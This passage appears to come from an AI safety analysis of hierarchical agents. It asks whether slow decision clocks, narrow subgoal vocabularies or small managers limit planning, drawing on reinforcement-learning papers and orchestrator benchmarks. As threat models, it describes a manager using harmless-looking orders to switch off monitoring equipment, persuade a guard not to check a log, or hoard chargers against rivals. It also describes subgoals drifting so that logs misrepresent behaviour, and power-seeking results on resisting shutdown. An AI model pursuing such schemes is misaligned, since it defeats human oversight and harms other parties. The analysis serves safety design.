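A slow clock reduces the number of plans the manager can choose from. If the manager picks one of K subgoals every c steps for T steps, it makes T/c decisions, so there are K^(T/c) possible sequences of subgoals. Picking one sequence takes (T/c) · log₂ K bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. For an episode of 1,000 steps and eight subgoals, that is 3,000 bits if the manager picks a subgoal at every step and 300 bits if it picks one every ten steps.

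| Decision interval | Decisions | Bits of choice | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 100 | 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 100 steps | 10 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |
| 500 steps | 2 | 6 | 64 |

These are open-loop plans, meaning that the manager fixes every order in advance. A manager that observes the situation before giving its second order has more strategies. If it can distinguish ten situations at that point, it has eight possible first orders and 8¹⁰ ways to assign second orders to situations, or about 8.6 billion strategies in all. Each run still follows one of the 64 sequences.

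The number of bits limits how finely the manager can select. With 6 bits, it can't tailor its behaviour to the details of a particular building or overseer unless the worker does that for it. A plan that requires choosing correctly among eight options 20 times needs 60 bits, which is more than the manager has even at an interval of 100 steps.

But we can't tell from the count what the remaining plans do. If one of the eight subgoals sends the robot to the room with the monitoring equipment, and the worker switches off whatever it finds there, the manager can choose that subgoal with only 3 bits. Whether any of the 64 sequences is dangerous depends on what the subgoals can express and what the workers can do.

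A list of 64 plans makes oversight easier. People could simulate every plan before letting the manager run, which would be impossible with 10⁹⁰ plans, and they could review both of the orders it gives in an episode. Klissarov and colleagues add that people may find it easier to follow and correct an agent whose decisions are steps like "reach the stairs" than one that outputs forces on its joints.

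A short list of sequences helps the manager in the same way. A manager that plans by search could work out the consequences of all 64 sequences to the end of the episode, and a fast computer could do the same for a billion if each took little time to evaluate. At an interval of 10 steps, the manager would need a more efficient method than trying every sequence.

### Why slower decisions can extend a manager's reach

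Long intervals also help a manager learn from distant rewards. In most value learning, the agent updates its estimate for one state partly from its estimate for a later state, so an error in the later estimate carries over to the earlier one. If each update spans one step, information about a reward 1,000 steps away has to pass through 1,000 estimates, each of which can add an error. Updates that span 100 steps reduce that number to ten.

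Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with a combination lock, a row of states with two possible actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state and the wrong one sends it back to the start, so the agent has to memorise the whole combination. They trained two versions of a standard method, one with updates that spanned 1 step and one with updates that spanned 64, on locks with between 256 and 4,096 states. The 1-step version deteriorated faster as the locks got longer. Its estimates were about as consistent with each other as the 64-step version's but much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and different learning settings helped little or not at all.

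They used the lock to explain why standard methods had done badly in their earlier tests on simulated robots. The robots had learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings, without practising. The four tasks were moving a set of cubes, solving two button puzzles with a robot arm, and getting a humanoid robot through a very large maze. Even with a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount, none of four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and all four methods failed completely on the cubes. The strongest method still couldn't solve every task when given a network up to 35 times larger.

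Shortening the horizon worked better. Flat agents improved on many of the tasks when their updates spanned several steps. Splitting the policy into a manager and a worker helped on a different set of tasks, including the cubes, even when both levels only imitated the recordings. A method called SHARSA combines the two changes. Its manager proposes several subgoals that resemble those in the recordings, estimates the long-run value of each and picks the best. Its worker learns by imitation how to get from one recorded state to another a fixed number of steps later. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, and no method mastered all of them. Park and colleagues caution that two levels reduce the build-up of errors without eliminating it.

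Like the value manager in the blocked-aisle example, SHARSA's manager compares scores and doesn't trace where each subgoal leads. The scores were better partly because each update covered a longer stretch of time. The coarse clock, which was expected to limit the manager, helped it learn which subgoals lead to good results much later.

Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, gives a simple formula for the trade-off. If each update by the manager adds an error of at most ε_H, and each update by the worker adds at most ε_L, the total error is at most

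(T/c) · ε_H + (c/k) · ε_L

where k is the number of actions the worker handles at once. The first term is the manager's share and shrinks as the interval gets longer. The second is the worker's share and grows. Suppose both errors are 1 and T is 1,000. A flat agent that learns one step at a time has a limit of 1,000. A hierarchy whose worker chooses single actions does best with an interval of about 32 steps, where the limit is 63. If the worker handles five actions at once, the best interval rises to about 71 steps and the limit falls to 28. A more capable worker therefore favours a slower manager. Jawaid presents the formula as an aid to intuition, since it leaves out much of what happens when neural networks learn.

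His system, HiQC, has a worker that acts in chunks. The table compares its success rates with those of two other methods.

| Task | Flat agent with action chunks | Hierarchy with single actions | HiQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, largest maze | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| Moving point, largest maze | 35% | 44% | 80% |
| Four-legged robot, largest maze | 1% | 68% | 68% |
| Arranging objects in a scene | 76% | 41% | 65% |
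| Button puzzle | 16% | 4% | 1% |

The flat agent in the table, from *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, had a discount factor of 0.999. This gave it an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps, compared with 100 for both hierarchies, but it never got the humanoid through the largest maze. The methods differ in other ways too, and Jawaid trained each only four times per task, but the result is consistent with those on the combination lock and FuN's scores on Frostbite, where a high discount factor alone also wasn't enough. Hierarchy helped most in the mazes, where the humanoid's manager learned over intervals of 100 steps. The flat agent did better at arranging objects and at the puzzle.

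Slowing the manager's decisions helps only up to a point. On the scene task, Jawaid found that very short intervals left the manager with most of the original problem, while very long ones led it to set subgoals that the worker struggled to reach. Chunks of more than 10 actions also hurt performance. FuN benefited from moderately long intervals too. Its scores fell when its designers cut the horizon of the manager's directions from 10 steps to one.

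A search manager also accumulates fewer errors because, as Klissarov and colleagues note, a model of extended behaviours needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time. If each prediction is right 99% of the time, a chain of 1,000 single-step predictions almost certainly contains a mistake, while a chain of ten 100-step predictions is entirely correct about 90% of the time. This assumes that the result of a 100-step order is as easy to predict as that of a single step, which is realistic only with a reliable worker.

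### Learning slowly and reacting quickly

A manager can learn on a slow clock and then act on a fast one. Suppose the manager has learned what each option is worth in each state if it follows that option until the option ends. While an option is running, the manager can compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and interrupt the option if choosing again is worth more. Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that interrupting options this way never lowers the expected return from any state, and raises it wherever there is some chance that a worthwhile interruption will come up.

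The manager switches only when switching has a higher value than continuing, so a single round of interruption can't do worse than the original policy. The same argument applies to each later round until the task ends.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated interruption with an agent crossing an open space to reach a goal as quickly as possible. The agent had seven options, each heading straight for a different landmark. When it went all the way to each landmark on its route, the trip took 600 steps. With interruption, it cut the corners and arrived in 474 steps, when the best possible route took 425. In another example, a controller had to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option stopped at 1 and another stopped at 2. Without interruption, the controller had to brake almost to a halt at 1, and the trip took over 200 steps. With interruption, it took 121. In both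 cases the manager kept the values it had already learned, so Sutton and colleagues call the improvement "nearly free". *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) later extended interruption to agents that maximise their average reward over time without discounting.

The warehouse manager could do the same. Suppose the robot's battery runs low 10 steps into a 50-step errand to a shelf. If the manager estimates a value of 3 for going to the charger and 1 for continuing, it can redirect the robot immediately, using value estimates it learned while deciding only every 50 steps. It would need to receive battery readings between decisions, and its estimates would have to be reasonably accurate for a robot partway through an errand.

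Recent methods deliberately use longer intervals for learning than for making decisions. Li and colleagues estimate values over long chunks of actions but train the policy to output only the first part of each chunk, which can be as short as one action. They prove that a policy can be near-optimal when the agent observes its state again after every action, even if it does badly when carrying out whole chunks. *SEAR* (2026) similarly trains with long chunks and runs with shorter ones. SHARSA's published procedure picks a new subgoal every time the robot acts, and Jawaid allows HiQC's manager to choose again after every chunk. For the humanoid, the manager learned over intervals of 100 steps but can choose every 5.

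A decision interval used in training is therefore weak evidence that the finished system will react slowly. The manager is limited to that interval only if something outside it withholds observations and blocks new orders between decisions. Developers would have a reason to remove such a restriction. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* observes that, outside imitation learning, the best-performing robot controllers replan as often as they can.

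### Orders that cover a long interactive task

Even an enforced slow clock limits the manager much less when the workers are capable. The robot beside the door had to wait for the manager because its worker could only walk to a waypoint. A worker that understands "go through when the door opens" would catch the first opening however rarely the manager makes decisions, as long as the order is still in force when the door opens. The worker then handles the timing, but the manager still decides the purpose of going through.

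Sutton and colleagues allowed for this from the start, because an option is a policy that responds to what happens while it runs. Their examples range from muscle twitches to "traveling to a distant city". A traveller still has to book a taxi, change trains and deal with delays, but the decision to make the journey can stand for the whole day.

Language-model workers can carry out orders of this kind. A worker told to "negotiate a lower price with the supplier" or "persuade the guard not to check the log" can read each reply, change its approach and continue for hours without consulting the manager. If the manager gives two such orders in 1,000 steps and picks each from eight options, its choices amount to only 6 bits. But the count of plans leaves out all the worker's choices, which let the system as a whole respond to everything the guard says.

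Such a worker can ignore what happens after its order ends and still be good at close control until then. A slow manager and a quick worker can therefore carry out a scheme together that neither could carry out alone. The manager picks the persuasion task because an unchecked log leads to more reward 900 steps later, and the worker persuades the guard even though its own reward doesn't depend on those 900 steps.

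However, longer orders make the worker less short-sighted. If the manager gives an order every 10 steps in a 1,000-step task, it makes 100 decisions and the worker has to look only 10 steps ahead. If it gives an order every 500 steps, it makes two decisions, but the worker may have to plan across 500 steps to carry out each one. If the worker can do that, some of the long-range planning has moved back to it, and training it only on its own order no longer makes it myopic in the sense that appealed to safety researchers. If it can't, the slow clock limits the system, which will fail at many of the useful tasks that need both a distant goal and quick reactions.

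## Whether a narrow set of subgoals limits the manager

Instead of slowing the manager's decisions, designers can restrict the subgoals it can set. In some systems, a manager that can give only individually harmless orders, such as moving a pallet or charging a robot, cannot do harm however far ahead it looks. To find out whether this is true of a particular system, designers have to work out what the orders do in combination as well as one at a time.

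### Four kinds of vocabulary

The simplest vocabulary a manager can use is a fixed list of skills, such as the five commands in Dayan and Hinton's maze. The manager picks a skill by name and can achieve only what some sequence of those skills can achieve.

A manager can also give the worker a target state to reach. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes versions in which designers select part of the state by hand, such as the robot's position, and versions that use the whole state. A manager limited to positions can send a robot to a switch but can't specify that the switch should be off. With the whole state, it can specify that or any other arrangement of the world that the worker can produce. Whole-state targets are hard to scale up, because if the robot sees through a camera, the manager has to generate an image of the target.

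Learned vectors, such as FuN's directions, are lists of numbers that acquire their meaning during training. Their effects depend on what the worker has learned to do in response, so people have to run experiments to find out what each vector does.

With free text, which many language-model orchestrators use, the manager can ask for anything it can describe. The limits then come from the worker.

| Vocabulary | Example of an order | What the manager can bring about |
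|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of skills | "go to the charger" | Whatever some sequence of the skills leads to |
| Target states | position (12, 40) | Any state it can specify and the worker can reach, plus side effects on the way |
| Learned vectors | (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) | Whatever the worker has learned to do in response |
| Free text | "find out why parcel 81 is late" | Whatever the worker understands, has the tools for and doesn't refuse |

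The number of subgoals is a poor guide to where the manager can send a worker. With just four orders, each moving a robot one square north, south, east or west, a manager can send it to every connected square of a warehouse, whereas a thousand orders that all end in the same storeroom can't move the robot anywhere else.

### How much return a vocabulary can cost

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much return a manager loses by having to act through its subgoals. Take any behaviour the robot could carry out for c steps, and find the order that produces the most similar results. Let ε be the difference that remains in the worst case. It measures how far apart the probabilities of the resulting states can be, averaged over the c steps with extra weight on the last. The manager's best return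 then falls short of the best possible return by at most

2γ · R_max · ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ^c)]

where R_max is the size of the largest reward. Suppose γ is 0.99, c is 10 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 100. The most the manager can lose is about 2 if ε is 0.001 and about 21 if ε is 0.01. Once ε passes 0.05, the formula gives more than 100 and tells us nothing.

This result can show that a vocabulary hardly limits the manager, but it can't show that a vocabulary limits the manager a lot, because good plans may not need the behaviours that the orders fail to reproduce. A designer who wants to rule something out needs the opposite guarantee, that any manager that tries it will lose at least a certain amount.

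The formula also holds for every reward that depends only on the state, as long as its size stays within R_max. A vocabulary with a very small ε therefore works about equally well whether the manager is rewarded for deliveries or for something harmful, such as locking people out.

Nachum and colleagues used the theory to learn vectors for simulated robots, most of them four-legged, that walked through mazes and pushed blocks. Except on the simplest tasks, these vectors were the only learned subgoals that worked nearly as well as hand-picked positions. Most of the alternatives made no progress, although one of them let the manager use the robot's entire observation as a target. In a task where the robot had to push a block through a corridor, the vectors came to depend more on the block's position than on the robot's, even though the designers hadn't told the system that the block mattered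 more.

### What a few skills require a planner to know

A manager with a short menu of skills can still plan elaborate sequences with a simple picture of the world, because the skills determine what it has to represent. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) prove in *From Skills to Symbols* that a planner can tell whether any sequence of skills is certain to work if it knows where each skill can start and where it can leave the agent. They also prove that no correct test can do without this information.

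The first example is a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. Its skills are approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and using it. The planner needs only four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open. The skills are much harder to build for a real robot than for a small grid world, but the planner still needs the same four facts.

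A larger example of such a planner uses a simulated playroom, where an agent has an eye, a hand and a marker. Each of the agent's 20 skills either moves one of these three over one of five objects or interacts with an object. The room also contains a monkey, which cries out if the ball hits the bell while the music is on and the lights are off. But the agent can press the green music button only when the lights are on. To make the monkey cry out, the agent can move its eye and hand to the light switch and turn on the lights, move them to the music button and start the music, and then return to the switch and turn the lights off. It then puts its marker on the bell and its eye and hand on the ball, and throws the ball.

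Making the monkey cry out takes 13 steps, and a standard planner found a plan of that length in under 3 milliseconds. The list of 20 skills doesn't mention the monkey, so someone who read it without knowing the room's rules would have no reason to think the agent could make the monkey cry out.

### Three harmless orders and two chargers

The same thing can happen when the manager has fewer orders to give and more is at stake than a monkey's silence. In an invented example, two teams of ten robots share a warehouse with 400 pallets and two chargers, and each team's manager gets a reward of 1 for every pallet its robots move. The first team's manager can give a robot only three orders: "move a pallet", "go to a charger" and "wait". A battery lasts two hours and takes six minutes to charge. Allowing for charging, each team moves 50 pallets an hour, so after four hours each has moved 200 and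 none are left.

Now suppose the first manager always keeps two of its robots on the chargers, rotating the robots so that the whole team stays charged. The other eight move 40 pallets an hour. The rival team can't charge, so it stops after two hours, having moved 100 pallets, and the first team moves the remaining 300.

| Time | First team's total if it shares the chargers | First team's total if it occupies them |
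|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 100 | 80 |
| 4 hours | 200 | 160 |
| 5 hours | 200 | 200 |
| 7.5 hours | 200 | 300 |

Occupying the chargers puts the first team behind for almost five hours, so only a manager that gives later pallets enough weight will choose this plan. If the manager discounts by the hour, occupying the chargers and sharing them are worth about the same at a discount factor of 0.72, an effective horizon of less than four hours. Sharing is worth more at 0.5 (94 against 80) and less at 0.9 (172 against 218).

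Every order in the plan is harmless alone, since a robot is supposed to charge its battery and a waiting robot does nothing. Deleting "wait" to keep robots from sitting idle on a charger wouldn't stop the plan if the manager can resend "go to a charger" to a robot that is already there, because the robot would stay put. Adding fifty more orders like "sweep the floor" wouldn't make the plan any easier. The danger depends on what sequences of orders can bring about, and the number of available orders is a poor guide to that.

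A value manager could learn this plan without search if it once left two robots on the chargers by accident during training and received an unusually high return.

### Why many rewards favour keeping options open

The charger plan depends on a particular reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options available is optimal for most reward functions. Many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries.

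Suppose a manager has two orders. One sends a robot to a dead end, and the other sends it to a junction from which it can go on to either of two bays. The dead end and the two bays are equally far away, and they carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The dead end has the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements, so the junction is the better choice in the other four.

The general result is that if the futures available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, with the places relabeled, the choice with more futures tends to be optimal. In the example, either bay can be relabeled as the dead end. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the result and notes that it holds at any discount rate, provided that each choice leads to a region the agent wouldn't otherwise reach.

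"Most" here means that if you take any reward function and swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting functions favour the choice with more options or are indifferent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that the share can be higher, and gives a toy environment where at least three quarters favour avoiding a dead end.

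The result can apply to a manager's own decision problem if its workers are frozen, it decides at fixed intervals and sees the full state, and the reward depends only on the states in which it decides. A narrow set of subgoals removes many branches from this problem, but staying on often still leaves more options than shutting down. Three subgoals may be enough for this, because if one leads to shutdown and another keeps the robots running with even two separate futures, staying on can offer a copy of what shutdown offers and something more.

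The theorem doesn't show that a particular trained manager will resist shutdown. It describes optimal policies, though Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned ones. It also counts reward functions without considering which ones people would choose. A designer can write a reward for having the robots off at the end of a shift, and such a reward may fall in the minority. In the charger plan, the theorem explains why the manager would keep its own robots charged, but the manager's reason to stop the rival's robots is competition for pallets.

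### How orders lose their stated meaning

Anyone reviewing a manager's vocabulary of subgoals assumes that each subgoal produces roughly the behaviour its name suggests. Training on return gives the manager no incentive to preserve that match, because only the resulting behaviour affects the reward. Nachum and colleagues allow for this in their theory by treating a subgoal as "an identifier to a low-level behavior", which needn't be the manager's target state.

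Suppose the workers also learn from the number of pallets moved. If a worker happens to push obstacles aside when it receives the subgoal "wait", and this raises the return, training will strengthen that habit and teach the manager to send "wait" whenever something is in the way. Eventually, the log would record "wait" while the robot was shoving a rival's robot off a charger. Workers rewarded only for following orders, as in the purely feudal version of FuN, have no such incentive to push obstacles aside when told to wait.

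Even if the worker is frozen and rewarded for reaching the stated target, the manager has some room to use targets as codes for other instructions. If a robot can cover 10 metres before its next order, a target 100 metres to the east effectively means "go east as fast as you can". The manager could also set a target behind a stack of boxes to make the robot push through them. The worker is still trying to reach the stated target, but the manager chose that target for what happens on the way.

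Restricting the manager to reachable targets reduces this problem. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, do it indirectly by adding the worker's return to the manager's objective:

manager's new objective = task return + λ · worker's return for reaching subgoals

They compare subgoals to signals between agents that have to learn to understand each other. Early in training, the worker can't reach any subgoal, so the manager can't tell a bad subgoal from a good one that the worker failed to reach. With λ between 0.005 and 0.02, the extra term encouraged the manager to set subgoals the worker could reach. In a task where a four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs, the best return rose from 3.04 to 4.10. Larger values of λ slowed or stopped training, perhaps because the manager can score well by setting easy subgoals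 when the worker's success counts too heavily in its objective.

This method lets a gradient pass from the worker to the manager, which FuN blocks to protect the meaning of the manager's directions. The gradient here comes from the worker's reward for reaching the stated subgoal, so it favours orders whose results match their meaning, whereas a gradient from the task's return would favour any code that raised the score.

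A manager that writes subgoals in free text could drift towards odd phrases that happen to get useful behaviour out of a frozen language model worker. Freezing the worker stops it from learning new meanings, but the manager can still find phrases that the worker responds to in ways nobody intended. Designers could counter this by comparing what workers did with a plain reading of their orders.

### Training a manager to choose safe subgoals

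Designers can also give the manager a wide set of subgoals and train it to avoid dangerous ones. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) tests a method of this kind called ITES. Its manager sets target positions 10 or 20 steps ahead. Each step that the robot or an object spends in a danger zone adds 1 to a total, which is supposed to stay below a limit over an episode.

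A learned cost model estimates how likely a proposed subgoal is to be safe, and training penalises the manager for choosing unsafe ones. Training also uses a learned world model to predict where the worker's actions will take it over the next few steps, and penalises the worker if the cost model rates a predicted position as unsafe.

Gorbov and colleagues found that penalising unsafe subgoals wasn't enough. The manager could learn to pick a target that was safe in itself but lay behind an obstacle, which left the worker to find a long way round. They therefore added an estimate of all the costs that would follow from a subgoal until the end of the episode. The manager's training minimises

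−(expected task return) + (penalty for distant subgoals) + (penalty for unsafe subgoals) + λ · (expected future cost)

The weight λ rises while the expected future cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The comparison with and without this last term covers one short navigation task, so it is modest evidence of how much the term helps in general.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost | Cost limit |
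|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, C-shaped maze | 88% | 15.2 | 25 |
| Four-legged robot, W-shaped maze | 35% | 183 | 200 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 42% | 12.8 | 25 |

Safe learning methods without a hierarchy mostly failed these tasks. SafeDreamer, a leading one, never succeeded at any of them, and it limited its safety violations in the C-shaped maze mainly by standing still. But "safe" here means staying within a budget, and in the W-shaped maze the robot spent an average of 183 steps in the danger zone out of at most 500. In the C-shaped maze, the results averaged 15.2 with a spread of 17.3. If that spread is the standard deviation across the five training runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, although the paper reports that the method stayed within budget in every run.

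Under subgoal penalties, the ITES manager chose targets that were hard to reach safely, while the manager in the charger example combined harmless orders into a scheme. In both cases, checking orders one at a time missed costs that came later. Gorbov and colleagues addressed this by giving the manager more foresight, through a cost estimate that runs to the end of the episode. Choosing subgoals safely therefore required the kind of foresight that a narrower vocabulary was supposed to make less of a concern.

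The estimate covers only the costs that designers have defined. If they had defined a cost only for collisions, the warehouse manager's plan to occupy the chargers would have an estimated future cost of zero.

### When a vocabulary does rule out an outcome

A vocabulary excludes an outcome if no sequence of orders can produce it, even as a side effect, from any situation the system might be in. Sutton and colleagues' hallway options couldn't stop a robot in the middle of a room, however far ahead the manager planned. Similarly, if a door opens only when its handle is turned and no worker can turn a handle, the manager can't send a robot through it unless a person or another machine opens it.

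Designers can exhaustively check which skills can follow which if each skill ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. For such skills, Konidaris and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each skill and an arrow from one skill to another if the second can always follow the first. With 20 skills, this takes 400 comparisons. An agent with such skills can plan only for goals that contain every end state of at least one skill. Konidaris and colleagues acknowledge that this is a severe restriction, but it would be useful for a safety check.

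But the graph needs changes before it can serve as a safety check. It has an arrow between two skills only where the second is certain to be available after the first, and a manager that can retry may use a plan that works one time in ten. A safety check should include every arrow with any chance of success and count the states a robot passes through as well as those where it stops. Konidaris and colleagues warn that small errors in learning where a skill starts or ends can make a workable plan look impossible. A safety check with such an error would rule out a dangerous plan that is possible. Skills that change only part of the world, such as picking up one object in a crowded room, are even harder to check, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

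The designers could instead find a condition that every order preserves. If the condition holds at the start and no single order can break it while it holds, then no sequence of orders can break it. In the warehouse, a suitable condition is that the first team never occupies more than one charger, because the rival's ten robots need a total of only one hour of charging every two hours and can share the other charger. "Go to a charger" preserves this condition when both chargers are free, which is why the order looks harmless alone, but breaks it when one of the team's robots is already charging. The designers could add a rule, enforced outside the manager, that refuses the order in that case.

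This rule excludes the plan at any discount factor and however well the manager searches, as long as the team can't block the second charger in some other way. For instance, if the manager could choose where its robots put pallets down, it could have them stacked in front of that charger. The rule also leaves the second charger empty when the rival team has the day off, even if the first team's robots are queuing to charge.

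When the manager gives orders in free text, designers can't list every possible order or test each one from every state, so they have to look for limits in what the workers can do. If no worker has the password to the monitoring system, the manager can't get the monitors switched off just by rewording its request, though it might still ask a worker to find the password.

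## Whether a small manager plans less

Designers could also make the manager small without changing its clock or subgoals. Planning takes memory to store a model of the world and time to work through it, so a manager short of both might have to rely on habit. But "small" can refer to four limits, and tightening one of them may make planning more likely.

### Four limits

The number of parameters limits how much a manager can retain from training. Memory across decisions limits what it carries over from one order to the next. Computation per decision limits how much it can work out before giving an order, and observation limits the information it has about the present situation. The table shows how each limit affects the managers from the blocked-aisle example, which chose using stored orders, stored values or a map search.

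| Limit | Stored orders | Stored values | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parameters | Covers few situations | Gives coarse estimates that miss rare situations | Works if there is room for the map and the search procedure |
| No memory across decisions | No effect if the present observation is enough | No effect if the present observation is enough | Starts every search afresh and loses what it learned on the way |
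| Little computation per decision | Almost no effect | Slight effect, since it scores each subgoal once | Looks fewer orders ahead |
| Narrow observation | Gives the same order in situations that look alike | Averages the returns of situations that look alike | Plans from an incomplete picture |

Suppose the search manager can detect the pallet only when the robot is at the second waypoint, and keeps no memory between decisions. When it detects the pallet, it turns the robot round. Once the robot is back at the first waypoint, the manager has no record of the pallet and sends the robot towards the pallet again. The robot goes back and forth even though the manager plans correctly each time from the information it has.

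Memory can also make up for limited computation. A manager that keeps its intermediate results can spread one search over several decisions, as the Sokoban network seemed to do when it walked in circles before touching a box. Limiting the computation for each decision does little to reduce planning if the manager can delay acting.

Language-model managers can store a lot outside their own networks. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) improved a manager without changing its weights. Another model read records of the manager's past runs and rewrote its instructions, which raised its success rate on GAIA, a test of research and tool use, by about 3 percentage points and cut the average cost by 18.5%. Counting the manager's parameters would miss whatever strategy those instructions contain. The manager can't act on the world directly and sees only the summaries, files and error messages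 that its workers return. But it can send a worker to find out more, so its narrow view limits it only weakly.

### When a search takes less room than a table

Hubinger and colleagues, who defined learned optimizers in 2019, give a reason why a shortage of parameters might encourage search. Training tends to favour simple policies. If a task calls for different behaviour in many situations, storing every response takes a lot of room. A search procedure in effect compresses those responses, because it can work out each one when it is needed.

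Suppose the warehouse has 20 waypoints, the manager can give four orders at each, and it receives a report of which aisles are blocked. A stored order takes 2 bits, so a table for one pattern of blocked aisles takes 40 bits. Every additional aisle that can be blocked doubles the number of patterns. The search manager needs a map of where each of the 80 orders leads, which takes 400 bits at 5 bits per destination. The search code might take another 4,000 bits, or about 500 characters.

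| Aisles that can be blocked | Bits for the table | Bits for the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4,400 |
| 6 | 2,560 | 4,400 |
| 7 | 5,120 | 4,400 |
| 12 | 163,840 | 4,400 |

With 12 such aisles, a manager cut from 200,000 bits of storage to 10,000 can no longer hold the table but can still run the search. At 3,000 bits, it can do neither. A designer who shrinks the manager only partway could therefore end up with more planning than before.

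Limits on computation instead favour the table manager, which looks up one entry, while the search manager may have to check all 80 links before each order. If the search manager has time for only 20 checks, it may never find the route to the bay. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that pressure for short policies favours search, while pressure for fast ones works against it.

The warehouse figures probably overstate the advantage of search, because they compare it with a table that stores every pattern in full. A rule like "take the first open aisle on the left" is shorter than either and might work most mornings. A value network that has learned to recognise blocked routes on a floor plan is another compact alternative. Parameter counts are also a poor measure of how complicated a policy is, since a large network can carry out a simple procedure. If training already tends to produce simple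 procedures in large networks, removing parameters will change less than the figures suggest.

There is little evidence either way. The Sokoban networks learned to form plans after training on 900,000 levels, which fits the argument but doesn't show that a larger network would have memorised solutions instead. A direct test would train managers of several sizes over the same frozen workers, give them all the same computation per decision, and then block an aisle. If the argument is right, the ability to reroute should stay the same or improve as managers shrink, then drop sharply once they are too small to carry out the search.

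*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Sakana AI, contains the closest comparison among language-model managers. Nielsen and colleagues trained managers with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to assign work to larger models. Both learned to use the same workers in the same proportions, but the 7-billion version scored higher on programming problems, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to its better instructions. The comparison doesn't show whether either manager searched internally.

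### What a manager can leave to its workers

A manager's planning has to account for what its subgoals lead to, but not for how the workers reach them. For example, the warehouse map has 80 links regardless of how many wheel movements each link takes.

Capable workers reduce the load further, because they bring knowledge the manager lacks. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested several models as managers, without training them for the role, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 4.7% when it had only basic tools such as web search and a code interpreter. When it could also call other models, including GPT-5, it scored 30.6%. A Qwen3 model about 30 times larger scored 32.8% with the same help. GPT-5 scored only 21.2% as a manager, and Su and colleagues attribute this to how often it passed work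 to the weaker GPT-5-mini. For these managers, having strong workers and using them sensibly mattered much more than size.

Workers can also draft the plan. In one of Nielsen and colleagues' examples, the manager tells one model to devise an algorithm and another to code it. In Trinity, another Sakana AI system, the manager can appoint a model as the "Thinker", which breaks the task down, proposes a strategy and can recommend which role should come next. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *TRINITY* that removing the Thinker lowered the system's average score on four tests from 70.4 to 68.7.

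*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose manager does almost none of the planning. The system turns a request in ordinary language into a formal planning problem, and a conventional search program looks for a plan. If the search fails, the system applies a repair routine and searches again. Fixed rules choose the routine in obvious cases, such as a syntax error, and a small language model chooses in the rest, for instance between removing invented actions and adding a missing fact. The small model learned by imitating a larger one, using only runs that ended in a valid plan. It did at least as well as GPT-5-mini in the same role, at about a forty-fifth of the cost. Like the driver who picked his café out of habit and used a map to get there, this one has habit at the top and planning underneath, so shrinking such a manager hardly affects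 how well the system plans.

### Small managers over much larger models

Trinity's manager is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, of which training adjusts fewer than 20,000. At each turn, it picks one of seven larger models to act as a Thinker, a Worker that carries out part of the task, or a Verifier that checks the answer. The process ends when a Verifier accepts the answer or, in the main tests, after five turns. The manager's reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues trained it by evolution, trying random variations of the parameters on whole tasks and blending the best ones into the next version.

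The Conductor, Nielsen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter manager, writes its whole plan before any worker starts. The plan has up to five steps, each with an instruction, a worker and a list of the earlier results that the worker may see. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for a plan the software can't read.

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to choose a tool or model at each of up to 50 turns. The reward is 0 if the task fails and otherwise depends on cost, speed and which tools the user prefers.

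| Manager | Parameters | Test | Score with manager | Best worker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 0.6 billion | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 86.2% | 83.8% (GPT-5) |
| Conductor | 7 billion | LiveCodeBench | 83.9% | 82.9% (GPT-5) |
| Conductor | 7 billion | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.5% | 84.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| ToolOrchestra | 8 billion | Humanity's Last Exam | 37.1% | 35.1% (GPT-5 with basic tools) |
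| ToolOrchestra | 8 billion | FRAMES (factual research) | 76.3% | 74.0% (GPT-5 with basic tools) |

The gains over the best worker are small but consistent. Some of them could come from making several calls to a model instead of one, so Xu and colleagues gave single models five times the usual output allowance. Trinity still scored higher. It did not win every comparison, though. On one test of general reasoning, Gemini scored 43.0 when it filled all three roles, while the full system, with seven models to choose from, scored 40.7.

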